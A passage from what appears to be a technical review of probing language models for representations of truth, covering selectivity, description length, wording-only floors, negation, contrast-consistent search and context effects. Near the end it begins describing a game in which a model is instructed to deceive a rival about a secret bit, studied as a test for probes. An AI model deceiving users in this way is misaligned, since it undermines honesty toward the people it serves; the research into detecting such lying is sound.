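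Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise selectivity as a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that a simple lookup table is the best possible solution to the control task, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language involves a good deal of it.

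*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels through prompts. The method scored 74.5 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This gap, known as selectivity, was the smallest of any method tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The model's own representations may make some arbitrary labellings easier to learn than others.

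Researchers still regularly use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original method to parts of speech. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) report selectivity instead of raw accuracy. They tracked 12 linguistic properties across 19 training stages of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. For properties that depend on two or three consecutive words, they assigned one random label to each pair or triple.

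*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses more elaborate controls. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a given position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which leaves position as informative as before but breaks the link with everything else. The probes' AUROC was higher than in the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For truth probes, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels within each topic or country.

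A probe that detected probable text instead of truth could still have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, therefore claims too much when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

### Probes on untrained models

Another control keeps the real labels but runs the probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well there, training the network can't explain much of the probe's accuracy. Random weights can still produce useful activations, because they mix information from neighbouring words and preserve much of it.

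Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo with a copy in which they had replaced every layer above the word vectors with random matrices. On parts of speech, probes scored 91.3 per cent on the word vectors alone, 95.7 per cent with the random layers added and 97.8 per cent with the trained ones. The random layers therefore produced more than two-thirds of the improvement that the trained layers did. Training mattered more for semantic roles (who did what to whom), where the scores were 81.1, 84.4 and 91.9 per cent.

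Truth probes should show a much larger gap between trained and untrained networks. An untrained network has learned no facts about the world, so a probe on its activations can succeed on statements of such facts only if the wording of the statements predicts whether they are true.

### Description length

Voita and Titov mainly proposed measuring how difficult it is to achieve a probe's accuracy. For example, Alice and Bob might both have the activations for a set of statements, while only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each true/false label takes one bit. With a shared probe that gives the correct label probability p, it takes −log₂ p bits, or about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

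Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total number of bits must include those needed to get one to him. In Voita and Titov's online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block uncompressed, both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process for each remaining block.

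Suppose there are 400 statements. If 50 examples are enough to train a probe that gives every later label a probability of 0.9, encoding the labels takes 50 + 350 × 0.15, or about 103 bits. If the probe performs at chance until it has had 200 examples and then does equally well, encoding them takes 200 + 200 × 0.15, or about 230 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the label in the first case is much easier to extract. Random labels would take about 400 bits.

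The other method, the variational code, directly includes the probe's weights in the code length. Alice sends a probability distribution for the weights instead of exact values, and the further it is from a distribution agreed in advance, the more bits she needs. Weights that can vary widely without harming the predictions take few bits, so a simple rule has a short code.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on real and random parts of speech. In ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), so selectivity was negative. The real labels still took fewer bits to encode, at 163 kilobits against 267 with the variational code and 173 against 302 with the online code. In the next layer, the random labels took more than five times as many bits as the real ones. Code length was also more stable than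 accuracy across ten probe designs. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of the designs, but the random labels never had the shorter code.

For truth probes, a short code would mean that a few labelled statements are enough to find the direction. This would be better evidence of an orderly representation than accuracy alone. But a correlate of truth can also have a short code if the model represents it along a single direction.

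### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more fundamental problem. If probing is supposed to measure how much information activations R carry about a label T, they argue, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between the label T and the activations R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Any trained probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, and the worry that a probe has "just learned the task" no longer applies.

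We then know in advance that the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, provided every sentence produces a different set of activations. Layers can't add information about the label, and they lose none because one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. A perfect probe's accuracy would therefore depend only on how much the sentence reveals about its label, which is a fact about language and not about the model.

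Their experiments on multilingual BERT, an early transformer, show that a strong probe may reveal little about what the model adds. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A strong probe on BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits, but a similar probe on vectors that ignore context reduced it to 0.39 bits. BERT's advantage was only 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the original uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages, the estimated advantage was negative. The true advantage cannot be negative, and these estimates reflect how hard it is to train good enough probes on limited data.

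Pimentel and colleagues concede that simple probes may still show how accessible the information is, which was Alain and Bengio's reason for using them. They call this "ease of extraction" and urge researchers to define it properly. Description length is one attempt at a definition. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum is a cruder one, and it makes the result sensitive to the choice of label, so a low score may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong label. Lee and colleagues give the example of Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes scored between 62 and 75 per cent when discs were labelled black or white, and 99 per cent when they were labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move.

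The objection is also weaker for truth than for parts of speech. A probe can learn from labelled examples that "walk" is usually a verb, but it can't learn from 283 labelled statements which country an unmentioned city is in. If it correctly labels statements about new cities, the knowledge almost certainly comes from the model, unless the wording gives away the answers.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

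In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trains classifiers on the text of the statements, without using a language model, to measure how well the wording alone predicts the labels. Garg calls the classifiers' accuracy the floor. A probe that scores no higher than the floor provides no evidence that the model adds anything beyond the wording.

For truth probes, the classifiers receive counts of single words, word pairs, and sequences of two to four characters, weighted so that those common to most statements count for less. Garg trains four classifiers: two based on decision trees, a neural network with two hidden layers, and a linear classifier. Garg then selects the one that performs best on statements held out from the training data and runs it once on the test statements. When the published probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another, the wording classifier is trained and tested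 the same way.

The other reference point is the ceiling, or the best score anyone could achieve from the full input. Garg calls the gap between floor and ceiling the headroom and rescales the probe's score as a share of it:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means that the probe did no better than the wording classifier, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling.

Garg's test of the method shows why the ceiling matters. Small transformers learned to combine the results of several noisy studies into one estimate, a task for which the floor and the ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the data became noisier, the share of variance explained by a probe for one of the quantities needed in the calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 0.78 of the distance from floor to ceiling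 before the change and 0.82 after it, so the drop came from the noisier data rather than a worse representation.

Garg then computed floors for the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. The wording classifier scored 0.46 on statements about cities and 0.53 on statements about companies, where guessing would give 0.50, and 0.62 on a set of common claims. It scored much higher on sentences that compare two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four". The floor was 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than", because the words for the numbers are enough to work out the answer. A perfect probe score on those sentences would therefore provide almost no evidence about the model.

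Training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another is more informative, because cues in the wording of one dataset seldom carry over to another. The table lists the accuracies Marks and Tegmark published for difference-in-means probes on LLaMA-2 13B and 70B.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
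| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 and 0.98 |
| Cities, affirmative only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 | not applicable |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 | not applicable |

In the test on negated translations, the wording classifier did no better than chance, while the probes misclassified 4 and 1 per cent of statements. The probes were trained on sentences about cities, which contain no Spanish vocabulary, so the translations must have come from the model rather than from the probes or their training labels.

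The two floors below 0.50 are that low because the cues reverse. Every city-country pair in the affirmative set appears again in the negated set with "not" and the opposite label, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs gets the negated sentences wrong. Likewise, a classifier trained on "larger than" gets every "smaller than" sentence wrong. Garg does not rescale these scores, since a classifier that is wrong this often isn't a sensible zero point. The 13B probe's raw score of 0.07 on "smaller than" is far below chance and close to the wording classifier's 0.00, which suggests that the probe had mostly picked up something other than truth, such as the order of the two numbers.

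The same method undermines some other well-known probes. Published probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on conversations with a chatbot. The wording classifier scored between 0.92 and 0.98, and each probe's score was within the margin of error of its floor. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so they can't be used to determine whether the model represents it. Probes for the locations of places around the world did better, achieving 70 to 77 per cent of the possible improvement over a floor based on spelling.

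These shares are approximate. Garg could not estimate a ceiling for the published probes on truth and set it to 1, which can only make a positive share too low. A better wording classifier might raise the floor, which would mean the published shares are too high. But the floor would have to rise a lot to change the conclusion for the two successful transfers. With a floor of 0.80, the 70B probe would still have 95 per cent of the headroom on negated translations.

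### A correlate that would pass every control

The results on translations are strong evidence that truth can be decoded from LLaMA-2. Luck, memorised words and cues in the text can't explain them. But a probe that detects the probability the model assigns to a sentence would also do well on held-out cities, because truth and probability are closely correlated there.

A probe that tracks probability rather than truth would also pass the other controls. Its selectivity would be high, because probability doesn't help predict random labels for countries. It would fail on an untrained network, as a truth probe should, because such a network has no useful estimates of probability. The code would be short if the model represents probability along one direction. The floor set by a wording classifier would stay near 0.50, because a classifier trained on a thousand or so statements can't learn which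 cities usually appear with which countries.

All these controls compare the probe with a baseline that lacks the information the model learned, so they can't show whether the probe detects truth or another quantity that the model computes from the same information. To distinguish the two, researchers need to test the probe on statements for which truth and its correlates differ, such as improbable truths and plausible falsehoods.

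The controls also do not show whether the code is near-binary or whether the model uses it. Garg presents floors and ceilings as a complement to experiments that change the activations, used beforehand to establish how strong the evidence from a probe's score can be.

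## Tests on new topics, negations and logical combinations

The true statements in a dataset usually differ from the false ones in more than truth, and a probe may learn any of these differences. Testing the probe on a different kind of statement narrows down which one it learned. If a feature correlates with truth in the training statements but not in the test statements, a probe that relies on it will score about 50 per cent on the test. If the correlation reverses, the probe will score well below 50 per cent.

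Good transfer is therefore evidence only against the probe having learned a correlate of truth whose relation to truth changes between the two datasets. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists properties that a probe could have learned instead of truth and still done almost as well on the paper's data, such as being true and free of negation, or being true and commonly believed. Testing on negated sentences would expose a probe that had learned the first property, but not one that had learned the second.

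If a probe trained on one kind of statement does poorly on another, the model may have no truth feature that covers both, or it may have one that the probe missed because something else separated the true and false training statements more easily.

### Statements that are true but improbable

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets for tests of this kind. Each dataset has one topic and one template, so its statements differ in little besides truth, while topics and templates vary widely between datasets. For four of the datasets, they measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text.

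| Statements | A true example | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Paris is in France. | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in Japan. | −0.63 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "uno" means "one". | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | −0.89 |

The sign changes because the model gives too little weight to "not" when it predicts the next word. After "The city of Paris is not in", it still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Negated sentences with high probability therefore tend to be false, so a probe that detects probable text should misclassify most of them.

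Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to detect probable text, using 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token, according to LLaMA-13B. These probes were accurate on the affirmative translations but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those in which truth and probability diverge. By contrast, Garg's comparison with wording-only classifiers showed that probes trained on affirmative and negated city statements transferred well to the negated translations, which text probability alone can't explain.

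Probes generalised much better when their training data included opposites. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the affirmative ones, average accuracy on the other datasets rose, mainly because the probes got better at negated translations. Adding "smaller than" sentences to "larger than" sentences also helped, although neither resembles the test statements. Trained on both kinds of comparison, all three of their probing methods scored above 95 per cent on translations for the two larger models.

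They explain the gain with a second feature, such as one that is high whenever the subject and attribute are closely associated, with or without a "not". This feature correlates with truth in the affirmative sentences and with falsehood in the negated ones, so the two correlations cancel out when a probe trains on both.

Plots of the activations support this account. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" sentences separate along the opposite direction to "smaller than" sentences, but in the 70B model both sets separate along the same direction. The two sets of city statements separate along opposite directions in the early layers of the 13B model. In later layers, these directions become perpendicular and then roughly align. Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models, and perhaps later layers, represent more abstract features.

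### Failures on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had already tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on negation. They rebuilt the classifiers for three late layers of LLaMA-30B, a 60-layer model. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example.

Classifiers trained only on affirmative statements about other topics scored 81 to 83 per cent on the affirmative facts and 37 to 41 per cent on the negated ones. A classifier that detected only association, and was right about 82 per cent of the affirmative facts, should have been right about only roughly 18 per cent of their negations. The actual scores suggest that the classifiers detected a mixture of association and something closer to truth.

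Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative facts and 550 negated company statements to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60 per cent, and they concluded that the classifiers were probably not finding a representation of truth. The small share of negated statements in the training data could also explain the low accuracy. The affirmative datasets contained about 16,000 statements, so only around 3 per cent of the training examples were negated, whereas Marks and Tegmark used equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The classifiers were also nonlinear, so their failure doesn't show that a linear truth direction is missing.

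Changes other than negation also cause problems. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tested the same type of classifier on factual sentences that a language model had written from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Accuracy remained too low to be useful in practice, even when the classifier was trained on sentences from the same source.

### A general truth direction and one that flips

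*Truth is Universal* offers a geometric explanation for the failures on negated statements. It approximates the activation a at the end of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the mean activation for the dataset, and each topic has separate datasets of affirmative and negated statements. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The second vector, t_P, also points towards "true" when a statement is affirmative, but it flips and points towards "false" when the statement is negated.

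For "Paris is in France", τ and p are both +1, so the activation is μ + t_G + t_P. For "Paris is not in France", both are −1 and their product is +1, so the activation is μ − t_G + t_P. The t_P term is the same in both sentences because it depends only on whether Paris and France are associated. It is in effect the association feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

For example, if t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.5), a difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements has a direction proportional to their sum, (1, 1.5).

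| Statement | True? | Activation minus μ | Readout of affirmative-only probe | Readout along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |

The affirmative-only probe gets both negated statements wrong, even though a direction exists that gets all four right. In general, its readout on a true negated statement is

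(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe scores below chance on negated statements if t_P is longer than t_G, and above chance if t_G is longer. The same geometric account can therefore explain why probes succeed in some language models and layers and fail in others.

*Truth is Universal* estimated the two vectors by least squares at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. The general direction separated true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated, with an overall AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The paper found a similar pattern in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models.

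A simple method is enough to find the general direction. With balanced training data, ordinary logistic regression reached 94.6 per cent on unseen topics, compared with 93.9 per cent for a classifier built on t_G.

The paper also tested whether two directions are enough to capture the variation related to truth. To remove other variation, it subtracted each dataset's mean and then averaged the activations of its true statements and of its false ones separately. Two directions, nearly identical to t_G and t_P, explained more than 60 per cent of the remaining variation. Adding German translations and statements with "and" or "or" produced no comparable third direction.

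After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the features it used didn't carry over to other topics. When they added "and" statements to the training data, the new probe did carry over to "and" and "or" statements on other topics. They therefore claim only that the models represent truth in at least two dimensions.

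None of this shows that the code is near-binary. Because τ can only be +1 or −1, the equation places all true statements in a dataset at a single point. Real readouts could spread widely around that point without changing the estimates of t_G and t_P, and the averaging removes the variation needed to test for two levels. Affirmative and negated statements also require slightly different thresholds along t_G, so even if each kind formed two tight clusters, the levels for "true" and "false" would differ slightly between them.

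### Other models and more complex statements

Bao and colleagues tested eight Llama models to see whether the direction for affirmative statements also works for negated ones. For each of six topics, they trained a probe on affirmative statements and tested it on the negations of those statements. Transfer failed on all six topics in the two 7B models. It succeeded on four topics in the 13B and 8B models, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

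They count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. In the two-direction model, such a score means only that t_G is longer than t_P.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the weaker models themselves lack a consistent truth direction. But a small model can have one even when a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails completely on negated ones. Vicidomini (2026) found this for Qwen2.5-1.5B in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. The direction estimated from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction estimated from both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, close to the ratio in the worked example.

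Statements joined by "and" or "or" also require the model to combine two truth values. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on single statements and found that all the probes transferred to both kinds of combination, though they did worse with "or" on three topics.

However, AUROC can't show that the model works out the combination. If the final activation only contained the number of true parts (0, 1 or 2), the AUROC would still be 1 for both "and" and "or" statements, because within each kind every true statement would have a higher count than every false one. The thresholds would differ, though: 1.5 for "and", which needs two true parts, and 0.5 for "or", which needs at least one. A stricter test would apply one threshold to both kinds, which would misclassify statements with one true part in one of them.

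Vicidomini also studied how much of the truth signal lies along one direction. The method takes pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one activation from the other, and finds the direction along which the differences are largest. The AUROC along this direction can be compared with that of a linear probe trained on whole activations. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were as follows.

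| Sentence pairs | Single direction | Trained probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of factual claims | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common errors | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32 per cent of a sample of CounterFact prompts. Vicidomini infers that truth is concentrated in one direction for facts the model has learned and more spread out for those it hasn't. The evidence is weak, because the gap is nearly the same in the first two rows.

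Vicidomini also compares 14 small models and claims that the gap shrinks within each family as knowledge increases, but the figures for two families contradict this. The larger Granite model scored higher than the smaller one on knowledge of the facts (34 versus 26 per cent) but had a slightly larger gap (0.150 versus 0.144). The instruction-tuned Gemma model scored slightly lower on knowledge than the base model but had a much smaller gap (0.007 versus 0.098).

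The jump in the third row is better evidence that the best direction varies with the kind of fact. But the jump doesn't directly measure the number of truth dimensions, because the trained probe can also use features that correlate with truth only in particular kinds of statement.

### Contrast-consistent search

Negation can also serve as a training signal. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training uses no truth labels and minimises the average of

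(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency, because exactly one of the two answers should be true. On its own, it would allow the probe to give every statement a probability of 0.5. The second term, the confidence loss, rules this out by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities.

The confidence loss also pushes the output towards two values. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are consistent but have a loss of 0.4² = 0.16. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that changing them to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.0001, whatever the model's own confidence. For a consistent pair, the loss reaches zero only if one probability is 1 and the other 0.

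A linear probe can produce near-binary outputs by scaling up its weights, without finding anything new in the activations. A CCS probe's near-binary output therefore comes from its training objective, and it would look the same if the model represented propositions by degree.

A probe can also achieve a low loss by detecting which answer the text contains and always assigning 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". To prevent this, CCS subtracts the mean activation of the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent remaining difference may not reflect knowledge.

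Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA-30B with pairs of simple sentences and their negations. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect "not". This probe had a hidden layer of 100 units. A linear probe is unlikely to fail in the same way, because subtracting each group's mean gives both groups the same average readout.

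CCS did better in the tests on unseen topics in *Truth is Universal*, where its accuracy averaged 84.8 per cent. But its accuracy varied far more between training runs than that of logistic regression, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points compared with 0.7. This is consistent with the search sometimes settling on a different feature.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raises the more general objection that arbitrary features also satisfy the consistency condition. For example, a probe could assign 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question that mentions a European city, and do the opposite for all other questions. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the output has nothing to do with the right answer. Low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe tracks truth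 specifically. CCS finds truth only if truth is easier to read from the activations than the other features that satisfy the condition.

### The exclusive-or puzzle

The probe in the European-city example has to detect whether exactly one of two things is true: the question mentions a European city, or the answer is "No". This is called an exclusive-or. If the activations contain only the two separate features, each along its own direction, the four possible cases form a square in which opposite corners have the same exclusive-or value. No straight boundary can separate the two values, so a linear probe can read the exclusive-or only if the activations also carry some trace of the combination.

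Informal experiments on LLaMA-2-13B suggest that language models often linearly represent whether exactly one of two features is present, even when the model has no obvious use for this information. One experiment took city statements and their negations and put "Alice:" in front of half the pairs and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had either "Alice" as the speaker or the word "not", but not both. An attempt to replicate the effect on another model, using the sentiment of product reviews, reached at most 75 per cent accuracy. That is no better than a probe can do by classifying three of the four combinations of features correctly and the fourth incorrectly.

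If models represented all such combinations strongly, it would be hard to explain why probes ever transfer. Let A be truth and B some feature that is absent from all the training statements, such as being about sport. On those statements, A and the exclusive-or of A and B always agree. If the two have perpendicular directions, and the exclusive-or has strength s relative to A, the readout of a difference-in-means probe is

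A + s² × (A xor B)

With s = 1, the training readouts are 0 for false statements and 2 for true ones. On statements about sport, B is 1 and the readout is always 1, so the probe can't distinguish true statements from false ones. With s = ⅓, the training readouts are 0 and 1.11, and those on sport are 0.11 and 1, so a threshold of 0.56 still separates them.

Transfer therefore depends on how strongly the activations vary with the exclusive-or. In the Alice experiment, they varied much less with it than with the features it combines. When directions were ranked by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared in the first, the speaker in the third, and the exclusive-or only from the sixth onwards.

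Interference offers a natural explanation for a faint trace. Suppose the model computes A slightly differently when B is present, for example because the same attention heads carry information about both. The activation then contains a small term that depends on the product AB. For features that are 0 or 1,

A xor B = A + B − 2AB

so a probe can read the exclusive-or by combining the directions for A, B and AB. If the AB term has a strength of only 0.01, the probe can give it a weight of −200. Its accuracy may then be close to perfect, although the model never computed the exclusive-or for any purpose.

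Others have replied that some of these combinations are useful. To compute whether a negated sentence is true, a model has to take the exclusive-or of association and the presence of "not". A model might also compute many combinations early on, before it has the information to determine which ones it will need. The evidence from untrained networks is mixed. A copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights did not reproduce the effect, but small random networks can make exclusive-ors readable if their input contains several copies of each feature.

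A model can't represent every such combination. Twenty-five features can be combined by exclusive-or in more than 33 million ways. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that making all such combinations of n independent features linearly readable takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. For n = 25, that is 5,793 dimensions, more than the 5,120 in LLaMA-2-13B.

The two-direction model of truth contains a strong exclusive-or. Up to a change of sign, t_P is the exclusive-or of truth and negation, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it appears to be longer than t_G. One possible explanation is that association is the basic feature and the model derives truth by combining it with negation.

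### Conjunctions as a test for two levels

Conjunctions, unlike exclusive-ors, can provide some evidence about whether a code is near-binary. Suppose the activations represent A and B along separate directions, with values x₁ and x₂. If both values are always either 0 or 1, their sum is 2 when A and B both hold and at most 1 otherwise, so a linear probe with a threshold of 1.5 classifies "A and B" perfectly.

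Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that A is true when x₁ is above 0.5 and B is true when x₂ is above 0.5. A linear probe can still detect A and B separately, each perfectly. But "A and B" is now true only in the top right quarter of a square, which no single straight line can separate from the rest without errors.

For a diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = c, with c between 1 and 1.5, the errors fall into three triangles. One contains points where both features hold but the sum is below c, and has an area of (c − 1)²/2. The other two contain points where only one feature holds but the sum is above c, and have a total area of (1.5 − c)². The error rate is

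(c − 1)²/2 + (1.5 − c)²

The error rate is smallest at c = 4/3, where it equals 1/18 + 1/36 = 1/12. The best diagonal line is therefore right 11/12 of the time, or about 92 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for always answering "no".

A nearly binary code can also pass the test. If every value lies within ε of 0 or 1, the sum is at least 2 − 2ε when both features hold and at most 1 + 2ε when only one does. These ranges don't overlap if ε is below ¼. Perfect accuracy on the conjunction therefore suggests a gap between the levels, which can't be inferred from perfect accuracy on A and B separately.

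The test is indirect, because a model may compute the conjunction separately and store it along a third direction. Three ReLU units can compute the smaller of two graded values, and a probe could then read "A and B" perfectly from the result even though both features are graded. A score of 92 per cent is also ambiguous, since noise in a strictly binary code could produce it. Restricting the probe to the two readouts for A and B would help, but those directions may also pick up part of a conjunction stored elsewhere.

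## Tests under changed context and instruction

"Paris is in France" is true whatever text comes before it. A probe that tracks only factual truth should give the sentence the same readout after a passage that supports it, after one that contradicts it, and in a prompt that tells the model to lie. If the readout changes, the probe may be tracking claims in the surrounding text, what most people believe, or the answer the model is about to give. A change isn't always an error, though, because some sentences depend on context for their truth. Whether "The children are wet" is true depends on which children it refers to, which only the context can establish.

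### How premises move the readout

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a probe's output for one sentence, the hypothesis, changes with the sentence before it, the premise. They used two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo-7B, all now old models. One dataset describes pictures that are not given to the model. For example, the premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". The other dataset covers school science, where the model may have already learned the answer in training.

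Each prompt calls the premise either "correct" or "incorrect". The table gives the average output of logistic-regression probes on Llama2-7b for hypotheses that follow from the premise.

| Prompts used for training | Topic | No premise | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premises | Science | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| No premises | Pictures | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Premises, all "correct" | Science | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
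| Premises, all "correct" | Pictures | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Even the probes trained without premises responded to them. On science, calling the premise incorrect removed about two-thirds of the rise, so the readout depended largely on what the text asserted. On pictures, it removed none of the rise for the first probe and less than a quarter for the second, which is hard to defend as a judgement of truth. The model has no other information about the picture to set against the word "incorrect", and denying that children are playing in water can't make it more likely that they are wet. These probes seem to have responded more to the premise's topic than to whether it was called correct or incorrect. The second probe's training could not have taught it to separate the two, because every premise in its training data was "correct".

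Irrelevant text also shifted the probes' output. For probes trained without premises, random characters in place of the premise shifted the output about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this effect. The measure counts shifts in either direction, so part of the effect may be scatter rather than a consistent shift towards "true" or "false".

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of affirmed premises in Llama2-13b towards "false" along the probe direction. The probe's output then fell by at most about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premise, and rose for hypotheses that contradicted it. The premise therefore seems to affect the probe's output for the hypothesis partly through this direction.

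### Rotation and stretching

A context can shift every readout by the same amount, or it can change the direction that separates true from false. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the second kind of change in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement they wrote four prompts, which instructed the model to support or refute the statement, with or without a relevant passage. They took the activation at the end of each prompt, just before the model began its answer. They then defined a truth vector v as the activation before the true answer minus the activation before the false one, and compared the vector with context, v_c, with the vector without it, v_n:

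cos θ = (v_c · v_n) / (|v_c| |v_n|)

If a probe trained without context has a weight vector of length 1 along v_n, the gap between its readouts for the two answers is |v_n| without context and |v_c| cos θ with it. A 60-degree rotation halves the gap if the vector's length stays the same, and a 90-degree rotation reduces the gap to zero.

In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers and was smallest near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones. It never reached zero, and on some datasets it grew again in later layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. Context also tended to lengthen the vector. On a set of claims about geography, the vector at LLaMA's last layer was about 9 per cent longer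 with context (its squared length was 1.18 times as large).

But these measurements are weaker evidence about truth than the term "truth vector" suggests. The true answer supports a true statement and refutes a false one, so each vector is the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, with a sign that depends on the label. Swapping the label reverses both v_c and v_n, which leaves the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths unchanged, so random labels would have given the same results. The study shows how context changes the contrast between two instructed answers. Adarsh and colleagues also found that steering along the vectors flips the model's output, but this fits that interpretation as well as it fits one about truth.

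### Aliasing

Two variables are aliased when they always agree in the training data. Even high accuracy cannot show which of the two a probe trained on those data detects. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value.

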